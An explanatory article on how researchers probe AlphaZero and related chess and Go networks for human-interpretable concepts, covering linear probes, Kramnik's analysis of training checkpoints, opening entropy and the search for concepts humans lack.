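# Human-interpretable concepts inside chess and Go value networks

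## How chess and Go value networks work and how concepts are looked for in them

A chess or Go program has to judge positions whose outcome it cannot calculate. For decades, programmers wrote the formula for this themselves, assigning points for features such as a rook or a well-sheltered king. Today's strongest programs use a neural network instead. A value network takes a position as input and outputs an estimate of the game's result. Some of these networks became strong through self-play, in which the system trains on games it plays against itself, without using human games.

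Human players explain why a position is good using concepts such as material (the worth of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility in chess, or ladders in Go, which are chases where one side threatens capture at every move. Since about 2021, researchers have been looking inside the networks for anything that corresponds to these concepts.

### The AlphaZero network

Most of this work starts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs:

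(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position. The policy head outputs p, a probability for each move. The value head outputs v, one number between −1 (the side to move will lose) and +1 (it will win).

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), co-written by former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, gives the fullest account of what lies between the network's input and output. McGrath and colleagues (2022) published a revised version in a journal under the same title. The chess network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Twelve show the current position, one for each type of piece on each side. The others give the seven preceding positions, castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The program always turns the board to the viewpoint of the side to move.

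The input then passes through 20 blocks. Each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, so 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers in all, which researchers call activations. If h stands for the activations, block number l computes

h(l) = ReLU( h(l−1) + g( h(l−1) ) )

where g is the block's own computation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A block therefore passes on what it received, with something added. The filters inside g cover only three squares by three, so anything that depends on a bishop's long diagonal takes several blocks to work out. After the twentieth block the two heads take over, and the value head ends in a function (tanh) that squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1.

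### Search and training

In play, AlphaZero combines both heads in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree explored so far until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the new value into the record of every move on the path. At each branching the search favours moves with a high average value, a high policy probability and few visits so far. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes out the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same plan. The search follows the move m with the highest

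V(m) + 1.1 × P(m) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(m))

where V is the average value found below the move, P the policy head's probability and N the number of visits to that move. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The first has P = 0.9, V = 0.10 and 80 visits; the second has P = 0.1, V = 0.05 and 4 visits. The formula gives about 0.21 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the next simulation goes to the second move even though both heads prefer the first. If its value stays low, its growing visit count will soon send the search back.

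AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move during training. If 600 of them went through one move, 150 through another and 50 through a third, the search probabilities π are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. They usually improve on the policy head's first guess, because they include what the search found further down the tree. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

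loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term fits the value head to the final result, and the second fits the policy head to the visit counts. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games. AlphaZero then lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine.

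This loss has no terms for pieces, kings or pawns. In chess the value head's only feedback is one number per game, the result, and the v that minimizes squared error is the average result. If positions of a certain kind lead to 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses in self-play, the ideal output is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This output predicts how AlphaZero would score on average against itself. It can differ from the result under perfect play, which for any chess position is a win, a draw or a loss.

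The target also depends on the rule for resigning. McGrath and colleagues let only 20% of their self-play games run to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned once the value head estimated its expected score at 5% or less (a v of about −0.9), so the network's own estimate helped decide the result it then trained on.

### Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and Stockfish

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outside researchers mostly study open-source relatives. One is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirm that its policy head trains on the search's visit counts and its value head on the final outcome. Older versions of the network were stacks of convolutions like AlphaZero's, but Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing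 Neural Network*, studied a version that is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 numbers per square through 15 layers. Information can cross the board in a single layer, and researchers can examine what the network has stored at a particular square. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that the current form of this design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating on the standard Elo scale and brought it tournament victories over Stockfish.

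Leela's value output has also changed. Early networks used tanh to produce a single number, as AlphaZero does, while later ones give separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss (Klein, 2022, *Neural Networks for Chess*). Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability still gives the single value, but the three probabilities contain more information. A quiet position with 30% wins, 70% draws and no losses has the same value, 0.3, as a wild one with 65% wins and 35% losses, so anyone who studies only that value cannot tell them apart.

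KataGo keeps AlphaZero's convolutional body, with up to the same 20 blocks of 256 channels, and starts training from random play. Its value head distinguishes only wins and losses, because the second player in Go typically receives 7.5 points of compensation and the half point prevents ties. Wu added two things that matter when looking for concepts. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, which gives it a richer training target than AlphaZero's. Its input also includes some precomputed features specific to Go, so finding one of those concepts in the first layers doesn't show that the network learned it.

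Unlike Leela, Stockfish searches by alpha-beta, a method that assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. On the fastest hardware Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second, which leaves no time for a network of Leela's size. In August 2020 its developers added a small network, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which has no policy head. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network.

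NNUE's training target is also different. The first networks learned to reproduce the scores that a search of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. According to *TL;DR*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, the usual target for such networks mixes a search score with the game's result. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. So NNUE largely learns to reproduce another evaluator's estimate of who is winning, and its information about actual results comes partly through that evaluator.

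### The handcrafted evaluation

Before NNUE, Stockfish judged positions with a formula that people wrote. Silver and colleagues give its general shape, a weighted sum

score(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

in which each φ is a feature that a programmer defined and each w a weight that the developers tuned partly by hand and partly by machine. The sum comes out in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. Many features have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two according to the stage the game has reached.

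In an example middlegame position, White has a king on g1, a queen on d2, rooks on d1 and e1, bishops on c4 and e3, and pawns on a2, b2, d5, f2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b8, rooks on d8 and e8, knights on d7 and e7, and pawns on a7, b6, f7, g7 and h7. The middle column below follows the descriptions in McGrath and colleagues' list of Stockfish 8's terms.

| Term | What it measures | In this position |
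|---|---|---|
| Material | Total worth of the pieces | Level: 30 points each if a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9 |
| Imbalance | Which combination of pieces each side has | Better for White, who has two bishops against two knights |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack | Better for White among the minor pieces: the bishops can go to 12 squares, the knights to 9 |
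| King safety | Pawn shelter, and enemy pieces aimed at squares near the king | Better for Black: White has no g-pawn, and Black's queen attacks h2 |
| Threats | Pieces under attack or soon to be | White can safely push the d-pawn to d6, where it attacks the knight on e7 |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of one's own half | Better for White, whose pawn on d5 guards c6 and e6 |
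| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a bonus for each step forward | White has one, on d5 |

Most of the terms favour White here, but king safety favours Black. The weights determine how much the missing g-pawn counts against the other terms, and two good players, or two versions of Stockfish, might well weight it differently.

Stockfish 16.1 removed the formula and left evaluation entirely to neural networks. Researchers still find the old formula useful because it assigns numbers to concepts such as "mobility" in any position, and can do so millions of times without a human annotator. McGrath and colleagues took 93 quantities from Stockfish 8, counting the values for each side and each stage of the game separately, and programmed 116 more, from "is in check" to the number of isolated pawns. They chose this 2016 version because chess writers had already compared its play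 with AlphaZero's in detail.

These labels have weaknesses. "King safety" here means whatever Stockfish's formula measures, and McGrath and colleagues grant that no individual grandmaster's judgement would match it. Stockfish also used its formula only in quiet positions, after a short extra search had played out pending captures, so the engine would not have used a score taken in the middle of a queen exchange.

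### Linear probes

With the labels in hand, a researcher can ask whether a network's activations carry the same information. In this field a concept is any function c that gives each position a number, or a yes or no: the mobility difference, say, or 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if it does not. A linear probe is a very simple model that tries to predict c from the activations h at one layer:

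ĉ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes this sum through a curve that turns it into a probability. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays frozen. McGrath and colleagues fitted them by minimising the squared error on up to 100,000 positions from human games, plus a penalty that pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero. They trained a new probe for every concept, at every block, at many points in AlphaZero's training, so they could plot where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable.

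The probe is deliberately weak because a powerful one could compute mobility by itself from the piece positions. Its success would then not show whether AlphaZero represents mobility.

For concepts with a range of values the score is r², measured on positions that the probe has not met before (30,000 of them in this study):

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy in the same way, so that coin-flipping scores 0.

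A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has only two activations and training has produced the probe ĉ = 2h₁ − h₂ for the mobility difference. Four test positions give:

| Position | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.5. The true values average 1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. So r² = 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95.

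That figure means little on its own, because a concept might be easy to predict from almost anything. McGrath and colleagues compared each result with three controls. The first is a probe on the raw input. If it predicted 2, 1, 0 and 1 for the four positions above, its squared errors would add up to 4 and its r² would be 0.6, so only the rise from 0.6 to 0.95 could be due to the network. The second is a probe on the same network before training, when its parameters are random. This control is needed because a block has more than twice as many numbers as the input, and mixing the input into more numbers, even randomly, can make a concept easier to predict. The third is a probe trained on random labels instead of the concept, to check whether a probe with so many weights was simply fitting noise, and it scored zero everywhere.

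The raw input used as a control already contains all the information about every concept on the list, because it shows the whole board and each concept is a function of the board. No later layer can hold more of this information, since by the data processing inequality, computing on a signal can preserve or destroy its information about something else but cannot add to it. A network can, however, put the information into a form that a simple probe can use.

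A network can make a concept easier for a linear probe to read without adding any information, as opposite-coloured bishops show. Players care whether two opposing bishops run on different colours because such endings are often drawn. Let x be 1 if White's bishop runs on light squares and 0 if it runs on dark ones, and let y be the same for Black's. The concept is true when x and y differ. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe on x and y predicts 0.5 every time and scores r² = 0. If the network also computes u = ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both bishops are on light squares, then x + y − 2u equals the concept exactly, and a linear probe that can use u scores 1. McGrath and colleagues likewise interpret a rise in r² from one layer to the next as information becoming more accessible to a linear probe.

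A low score is harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable queen with an activation at the queen's square. The activations contain all the information needed, but the penalty on weights restricts the probe to the squares where queens are most often captured, so r² falls below 1. A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept. No probe by itself shows that the value head uses what the probe found.

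Another limit of probes is that they find only concepts someone thought to label. To get around this, McGrath and colleagues also split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using labels, then looked at where on the board each pattern was strong. Some patterns were immediately clear, such as a count of the enemy pieces that could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained.

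AlphaZero's published loss function trains the value head with the term (z − v)², where v is the head's estimate and z is the result of the game. Because this objective is known, chess and Go value networks are a good place to test whether an investigator could work out what a network estimates from its activations alone. That test is hard to run on systems whose objective is in doubt. An investigator with a full set of probes could list material, mobility, king safety and many other concepts. The question is whether they could then tell that the network estimates who will win, rather than who has more material or the safer king, even when it judges positions better than any person who might check the answer.

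## The view that the networks learn human concepts

On one view, a network that learns chess by self-play also learns many of the concepts that human players use, and fairly simple tools can find them in its activations. The main evidence for this is the probing study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues.

AlphaZero is a demanding test of this view because it was trained without human games, and its loss function doesn't reward it for playing like a human. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to particular kinds of object, and the activations of language models reflect the grammar of a sentence. But those networks had learned from text people wrote or pictures people had labeled, so they could have picked up the concepts from the data. If human concepts also appear in AlphaZero, the most likely explanation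 is that they are useful for playing chess well.

### How the study tracked concepts

McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, collected every position in them and removed the duplicates. They drew the positions for training and testing each probe from this pool, along with a separate set for tuning it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Otherwise, a probe for a rare concept, such as a threat of checkmate, could have been right nearly every time by always outputting "no". Balancing the examples reduced the amount of data, and the rarest concept had 50,363 training positions.

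The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. They studied the network without its search, so their results describe what it computes from a position before any search of continuations. Testing for 209 concepts at 21 places in the network (the input and the 20 blocks) takes more than 4,000 probes per checkpoint.

To make sense of so many scores, they drew a "what–when–where plot" for each concept. "What" is the concept, "when" is the training step and "where" is the block. The height of the plot at each point is the probe's score on the test positions. The table below gives invented scores for a typical concept.

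| Training steps | Input | Block 5 | Block 10 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 64,000 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The plot includes two of the controls. One is the input column, which is the same in every row because training does not change the board, and the other is the top row, which comes from the untrained network. Along the bottom row, the concept becomes easier to read up to about block 10, then stays about equally easy. The columns show that most of the learning took place between 16,000 and 64,000 steps.

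### What the probes found

In many of the real plots, scores stay low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. Then they rise quickly, and they increase from block to block before levelling off, typically after the tenth block. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does the computation relevant to these concepts fairly early in its 20 blocks. They suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features not on their list.

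Stockfish's total score, the sum of all its terms, is among the clearest cases. From about the tenth block of the trained network, a linear probe predicts it with an r² above 0.75. Because r² is based on squared errors, an r² of 0.75 still means a typical error of about half the typical spread in scores (the square root of the unexplained 0.25). If Stockfish's scores usually lay two pawns from their average, the probe would then usually be off by about one pawn, which can be enough to decide a game. Some of the worst misses come from positions in the middle of a queen exchange, which Stockfish's formula was never meant to judge.

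This result is also the easiest for a sceptic to explain, because Stockfish's total estimates who stands better, and the activations of any network that predicts results well should correlate with it. The narrower concepts are better evidence. McGrath and colleagues could also predict from the activations whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the enemy queen and whether it has a pawn pinned to its king (one that cannot leave the line of attack without exposing the king). A program could estimate the result fairly well without identifying pinned pawns as such, so finding this concept in AlphaZero's activations is evidence about how it organises a position.

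The probe for mate threats behaves differently from most. It tests whether the opponent could checkmate the side to move if the opponent were allowed to move now. For example, White threatens mate if Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no other piece able to defend the back rank, while White has a rook that can reach e8. The rook would give check along the back rank, and Black's own pawns would block the king's escape. If the h7 pawn were on h6 instead, there would be no threat, because the king could step to h7. The two positions have the same material. Telling them apart requires considering a move that has not been played and the king's possible replies.

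The probe's score for mate threats keeps rising through the whole network instead of levelling off halfway. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that later blocks continue to process threats, and that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves. They say only that it "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. This caution seems right, because a probe could do fairly well by detecting exposed kings, which often occur with mate threats.

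McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second network, trained from a different random starting point, and found the same general pattern. A single network might have learned these concepts by chance. Two networks are a small sample, but they suggest that the game and the training method lead networks to form these representations.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

A probe could find a concept in a network's activations even if the concept had no visible effect on play. McGrath and colleagues therefore had Kramnik study games between checkpoints from one training run before he saw the study's other results. They used checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps and generated 100 games between each consecutive pair.

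AlphaZero's 32,000-step network won all 100 games against its 16,000-step one. Kramnik attributed this to a difference in how well they evaluated material. In his view, the 16,000-step network valued the pieces only crudely, misjudged complicated exchanges and lost material in them. By 32,000 steps, AlphaZero evaluated material well and could exploit these mistakes.

The 64,000-step network won 79 games against the 32,000-step network, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference between them was in king safety, especially in positions where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The 32,000-step network underestimated attacks in which its opponent gave up material for lasting pressure, and it overestimated its own attacks. He also thought the 64,000-step network was somewhat better at everything.

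The gap narrowed after that. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step network against its predecessor, which accounts for only 80 of the 100 games. Kramnik thought the 128,000-step network was much better at identifying attacks that would work. It would sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend accurately and win with the extra material. He saw less of a difference in quiet manoeuvring and endgames.

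Human beginners also learn in roughly this order, with material first and king safety and attack later. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com news report, Doggers adds that Kramnik thought tactical skill came before positional skill. The researchers looked for support by generating games from two sets of openings, one that usually leads to sharp play and one to quiet play. They considered the result circumstantial.

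Kramnik's account matches the probes on timing, since he placed the solid grasp of material at 32,000 steps, where many of the plots begin to rise. It also matches a separate analysis in which material helped predict the value head's output earlier than king safety or mobility did. But his account is one expert's reading of a few hundred games. A description such as "understands king safety" fits the moves, but many different computations could produce them.

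### Different routes through the openings

McGrath and colleagues compared the policy head's choice of first move during AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded human games, and found that AlphaZero acquired opening knowledge in almost the reverse way to people. One might expect the two to be similar if AlphaZero ends up with human concepts.

They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

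where p(m) is the probability of each first move m. White has 20 legal first moves, so a player who chose evenly among them would have an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. That is where AlphaZero begins. After a million steps the average over several training runs is 2.86 bits, about as much variety as an even choice among seven moves. Human games from 1400 to 1800 have only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, the move that players write as 1.e4. By the end of the twentieth century the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves.

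Human players began with one favourite opening move and added alternatives, while AlphaZero began by trying every move and discarded most of them. In ChessBase's article on McGrath and colleagues' work, Kapishnikov explains that the network starts with random parameters, so it tries all the moves at first and learns only through self-play that many are poor. The comparison is uneven, because the archive of human games mostly records fairly accomplished players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. AlphaZero's self-play games are also fast and have added randomness, so McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into its preference late in training for 1.d4, the queen's pawn opening.

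AlphaZero's opening play changes at about the same time as many concepts become readable in the network. Its opening choices stay close to random for the first 25,000 training steps, and then standard moves take over within a short period. For example, the policy head's total probability for Black's four most classical replies to 1.e4 rises from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needs some representation of material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. That is plausible, though the timing alone doesn't rule out that both changes simply result from the network getting stronger.

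Separate training runs can also end in different places. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black has two main third moves, 3…a6 and 3…Nf6, and many experts today consider them equally good. The second, known as the Berlin defence, had a lesser reputation until Kramnik took it up at the top level. After a million steps, four runs of AlphaZero gave them these probabilities:

| Move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
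|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3…a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3…Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

A likely reason for such lopsided figures is that training amplifies small differences. A move that the policy head already favours gets more visits, and the head then trains on those visits. Tomašev, one of the study's authors, told Doggers that because nobody can restart human history, retraining AlphaZero could help show whether chess theory has a natural order of development. He said the runs agree to some extent, but by no means completely.

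In the Ruy Lopez result, two runs produced much the same pattern of concepts, so an investigator probably could not tell from a list of readable concepts which defence a particular run prefers.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Some of the results in McGrath and colleagues' own study fit the view less well. As AlphaZero gets stronger, its activations become better at predicting Stockfish's threats term, then eventually worse. Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. The imbalance term can be predicted from early blocks but not from the last one, from which both heads take their input. McGrath and colleagues think this fits with imbalance having no direct role in the network's evaluation.

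This fading may mean that AlphaZero replaced the simple human concept with something better, used the information early on and then discarded it, or kept it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The labels also come from a 2016 formula, so a network that departs from them may still agree with what a grandmaster means by a threat. A strong player gives little weight to a threat that the opponent can easily meet, but a formula that awards fixed bonuses may still count it. Doggers notes that Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, in their book on AlphaZero's games, had already concluded from its play that it evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8.

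Other concepts never became readable, including some about pawns that any club player would recognise. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero lacks them, because a low score can have several causes. But it does mean that the case for human concepts rests on many, but not all, of the concepts on a long list.

Successful probes may be detecting correlates of the concepts rather than the concepts themselves. Suppose the king is exposed in 80% of positions with a mate threat and in 20% of positions without one. A probe that detected only exposed kings would be right 80% of the time on a balanced test, or 0.6 when accuracy is rescaled so that chance scores 0. The plot would appear to show the network learning the concept of a mate threat, even though the network might not represent mate threats at all. Comparing the score with those of probes on the raw input and on an untrained network doesn't rule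 this out, because a trained network may well have learned to detect exposed kings.

In chess, it is rarely possible to change one concept and hold everything else fixed to see how the network responds. McGrath and colleagues explain this with the example of a pinned queen. Suppose Black's queen on d7 stands between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8. Removing the bishop undoes the pin but changes the material. Moving the bishop elsewhere changes its mobility and probably ends the attack on the queen. Moving the king off the diagonal leaves the queen under attack but alters the king's safety. Any difference in the network's output could be due to these side effects instead of the pin.

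McGrath and colleagues present their results as correlations and do not claim to show what causes the network's output. A parallel study of the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), used probes and also tested whether AlphaZero could use each concept to win.

The evidence is also limited to positions from human games, where the usual relations between concepts hold. For example, the side with more material is usually winning, and exposed kings usually come under attack. A commenter discussing McGrath and colleagues' paper on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that we can learn little from activations in normal games about positions that an adversary has designed to mislead the network.

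### What the view claims

McGrath and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that people can find many human concepts in a network trained without human examples, and that closer examination could therefore reveal more. They also say that they are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero. In the LessWrong discussion, one author called the work "meta-interpretability", meaning that it studied whether interpreting such a network should be possible in principle. If the probes had found nothing, there would have been little hope of explaining the network's judgements in terms a chess player could follow.

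*[ASoT] Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects the result to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that many different learning systems will settle on similar concepts because of how the world is structured. AlphaZero supports the hypothesis, since it learned fairly interpretable concepts without human data. But it is a single case, and perhaps an easy one. The LessWrong commenter argued that some overlap was to be expected, because people invented chess, have studied it for centuries and are rather good at it. The commenter also saw a large explanatory gap, since even the "interpretable" concepts score well below an r² of 1, and suspected that a system might become less human as it improved.

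The probe for Stockfish's threats term became less accurate late in training, which gives that suspicion some support. But the probe for Stockfish's total score was most accurate on the network trained for the full million steps, so AlphaZero's representations had not become unrecognisable overall as it grew stronger. The evidence favours an intermediate view, that a strong network can keep much of what people know about chess while moving away from particular human formulas.

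It is less clear whether the approach would work outside board games. Programmers had already turned chess concepts into code, so the researchers could label every position with almost no effort. *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a short outside comment on the study, expresses more hope for interpretability because of the results, but also doubt that anyone could write such reliable definitions for fuzzier subjects.

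Even in chess, the list of human concepts may be incomplete. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in some patterns that make little sense to people, and that human players might be missing something important. McGrath and colleagues end their paper by asking whether researchers can go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it.

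## The view that the networks hold concepts humans lack

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have learned things about the game that no person knows. Probes cannot find such knowledge because they depend on human labels. On this view, the network's most valuable knowledge is missing from every list of chess concepts.

The best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both the commentators and Lee, one of the world's strongest Go players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. But a surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, since a deep search can find such a move by applying ordinary concepts to thousands of positions.

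In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts inside the chess network and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Five of the six researchers had worked on the earlier probing study. Many details of the method appear only in their longer 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

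"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" suggests that superhuman play could come from sheer calculation, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people do not have. It sets calculation aside and calls both of the others "superhuman knowledge", so an unusual use of a familiar idea also counts.

### From search results to concept vectors

Schut and colleagues assume, as in linear probing, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They look for these directions using AlphaZero's own search instead of human labels. If the search ranked one line of play above another, there was probably some basis for the ranking, and that basis may show up as a difference between the activations along the two lines.

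The researchers generated 1,308 AlphaZero games from a variety of openings. To focus on what AlphaZero learned late, when it was already very strong, they kept the 3,974 positions in which the policy heads of the fully trained version and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, ranked different moves first.

For each position, they ran the tree search and took the line it chose, to a depth of five or ten moves by either side, along with lines it had explored and rejected. A rejected line had to be clearly worse, with a value at least 0.2 lower or a visit count at least 10% lower, because a choice between two equally good lines could be arbitrary. Some rejected lines diverged from the chosen line at the first move, and others diverged later.

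The researchers then fed every position on these lines into the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) those after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t and j

Here v · z is a weighted sum like the one a probe computes, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The inequalities require the chosen line to score at least as high as every rejected line at every depth. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most weights to zero, so the vector contains as little as possible beyond what separates the lines. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequalities are reversed.

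As printed, the problem also has the useless solution v = 0, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the lines. Suppose the gap is 1 and a layer has only three activations:

| Position | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After two moves | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 in both rows. It gives zero weight to the second activation, which is higher in the chosen line after one move but lower after two.

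The real problem is much less constrained. Layer 19, the last layer before the heads separate, has 16,384 activations, but the lines from one starting position give at most several dozen inequalities. Very many vectors could satisfy them, and the sparsest may not be one that AlphaZero uses. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors will represent known concepts or fit only a single position.

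A vector that merely tracked the network's estimate of who is winning could also satisfy the inequalities. The search rejects a line largely because the value head gives lower estimates along it, so such a vector would separate chosen lines from rejected ones in most positions. The preference for sparse vectors should make such a vector less likely to be found.

The researchers checked the method on concepts with human labels by counting how often the inequalities held in examples the solver had not used. At layer 19, they held in 99% of cases for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles and 76% for Stockfish's terms, compared with about half for a random vector. The method can therefore recover familiar concepts, though its accuracy varies by concept.

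### Filtering for concepts that are useful and new

Schut and colleagues define a useful concept as one that a student can learn and apply to a new problem. To test for this, they searched AlphaZero's games for prototypes, their term for other positions in which the vector's inequalities held. They used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as the student and the final network as the teacher.

The student had to be ignorant of the concept, so they chose the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matched the teacher's in less than 20% of the prototypes. They then trained it on some of the prototypes to reduce

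loss = Σ KL( π_teacher(x), π_student(x) )

where π is the policy head's set of move probabilities for position x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Finally they counted how often the student chose the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen. For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes learned that concept faster than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better training material in general, as well as teaching a particular concept.

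This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so we cannot tell from this figure how many vectors failed because the teaching had no effect.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a concept is new to people, because the student may not know things that any club player knows. In the plotted examples, the student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations, a stage at which Kramnik thought it still misjudged complicated exchanges.

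The researchers therefore added a filter for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the top k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human-game directions) − (error using AlphaZero-game directions)

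They kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. With errors of 0.30 and 0.25, for instance, the novelty would be 0.05 and the vector would pass at that k. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching stage and 17 or 18 passed both.

Nearly three quarters of the vectors passed the novelty filter, which is not very surprising. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so those games would probably express them somewhat better than human games would, even if the concepts were old.

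### What the rank comparison can show

The same two sets of activations provide the broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions it spans. For example, (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the second is twice the first. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

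| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the shared body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5% more. The input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games, so the network responds to the two kinds of game differently in a way that this simple measure of how varied the positions are does not predict.

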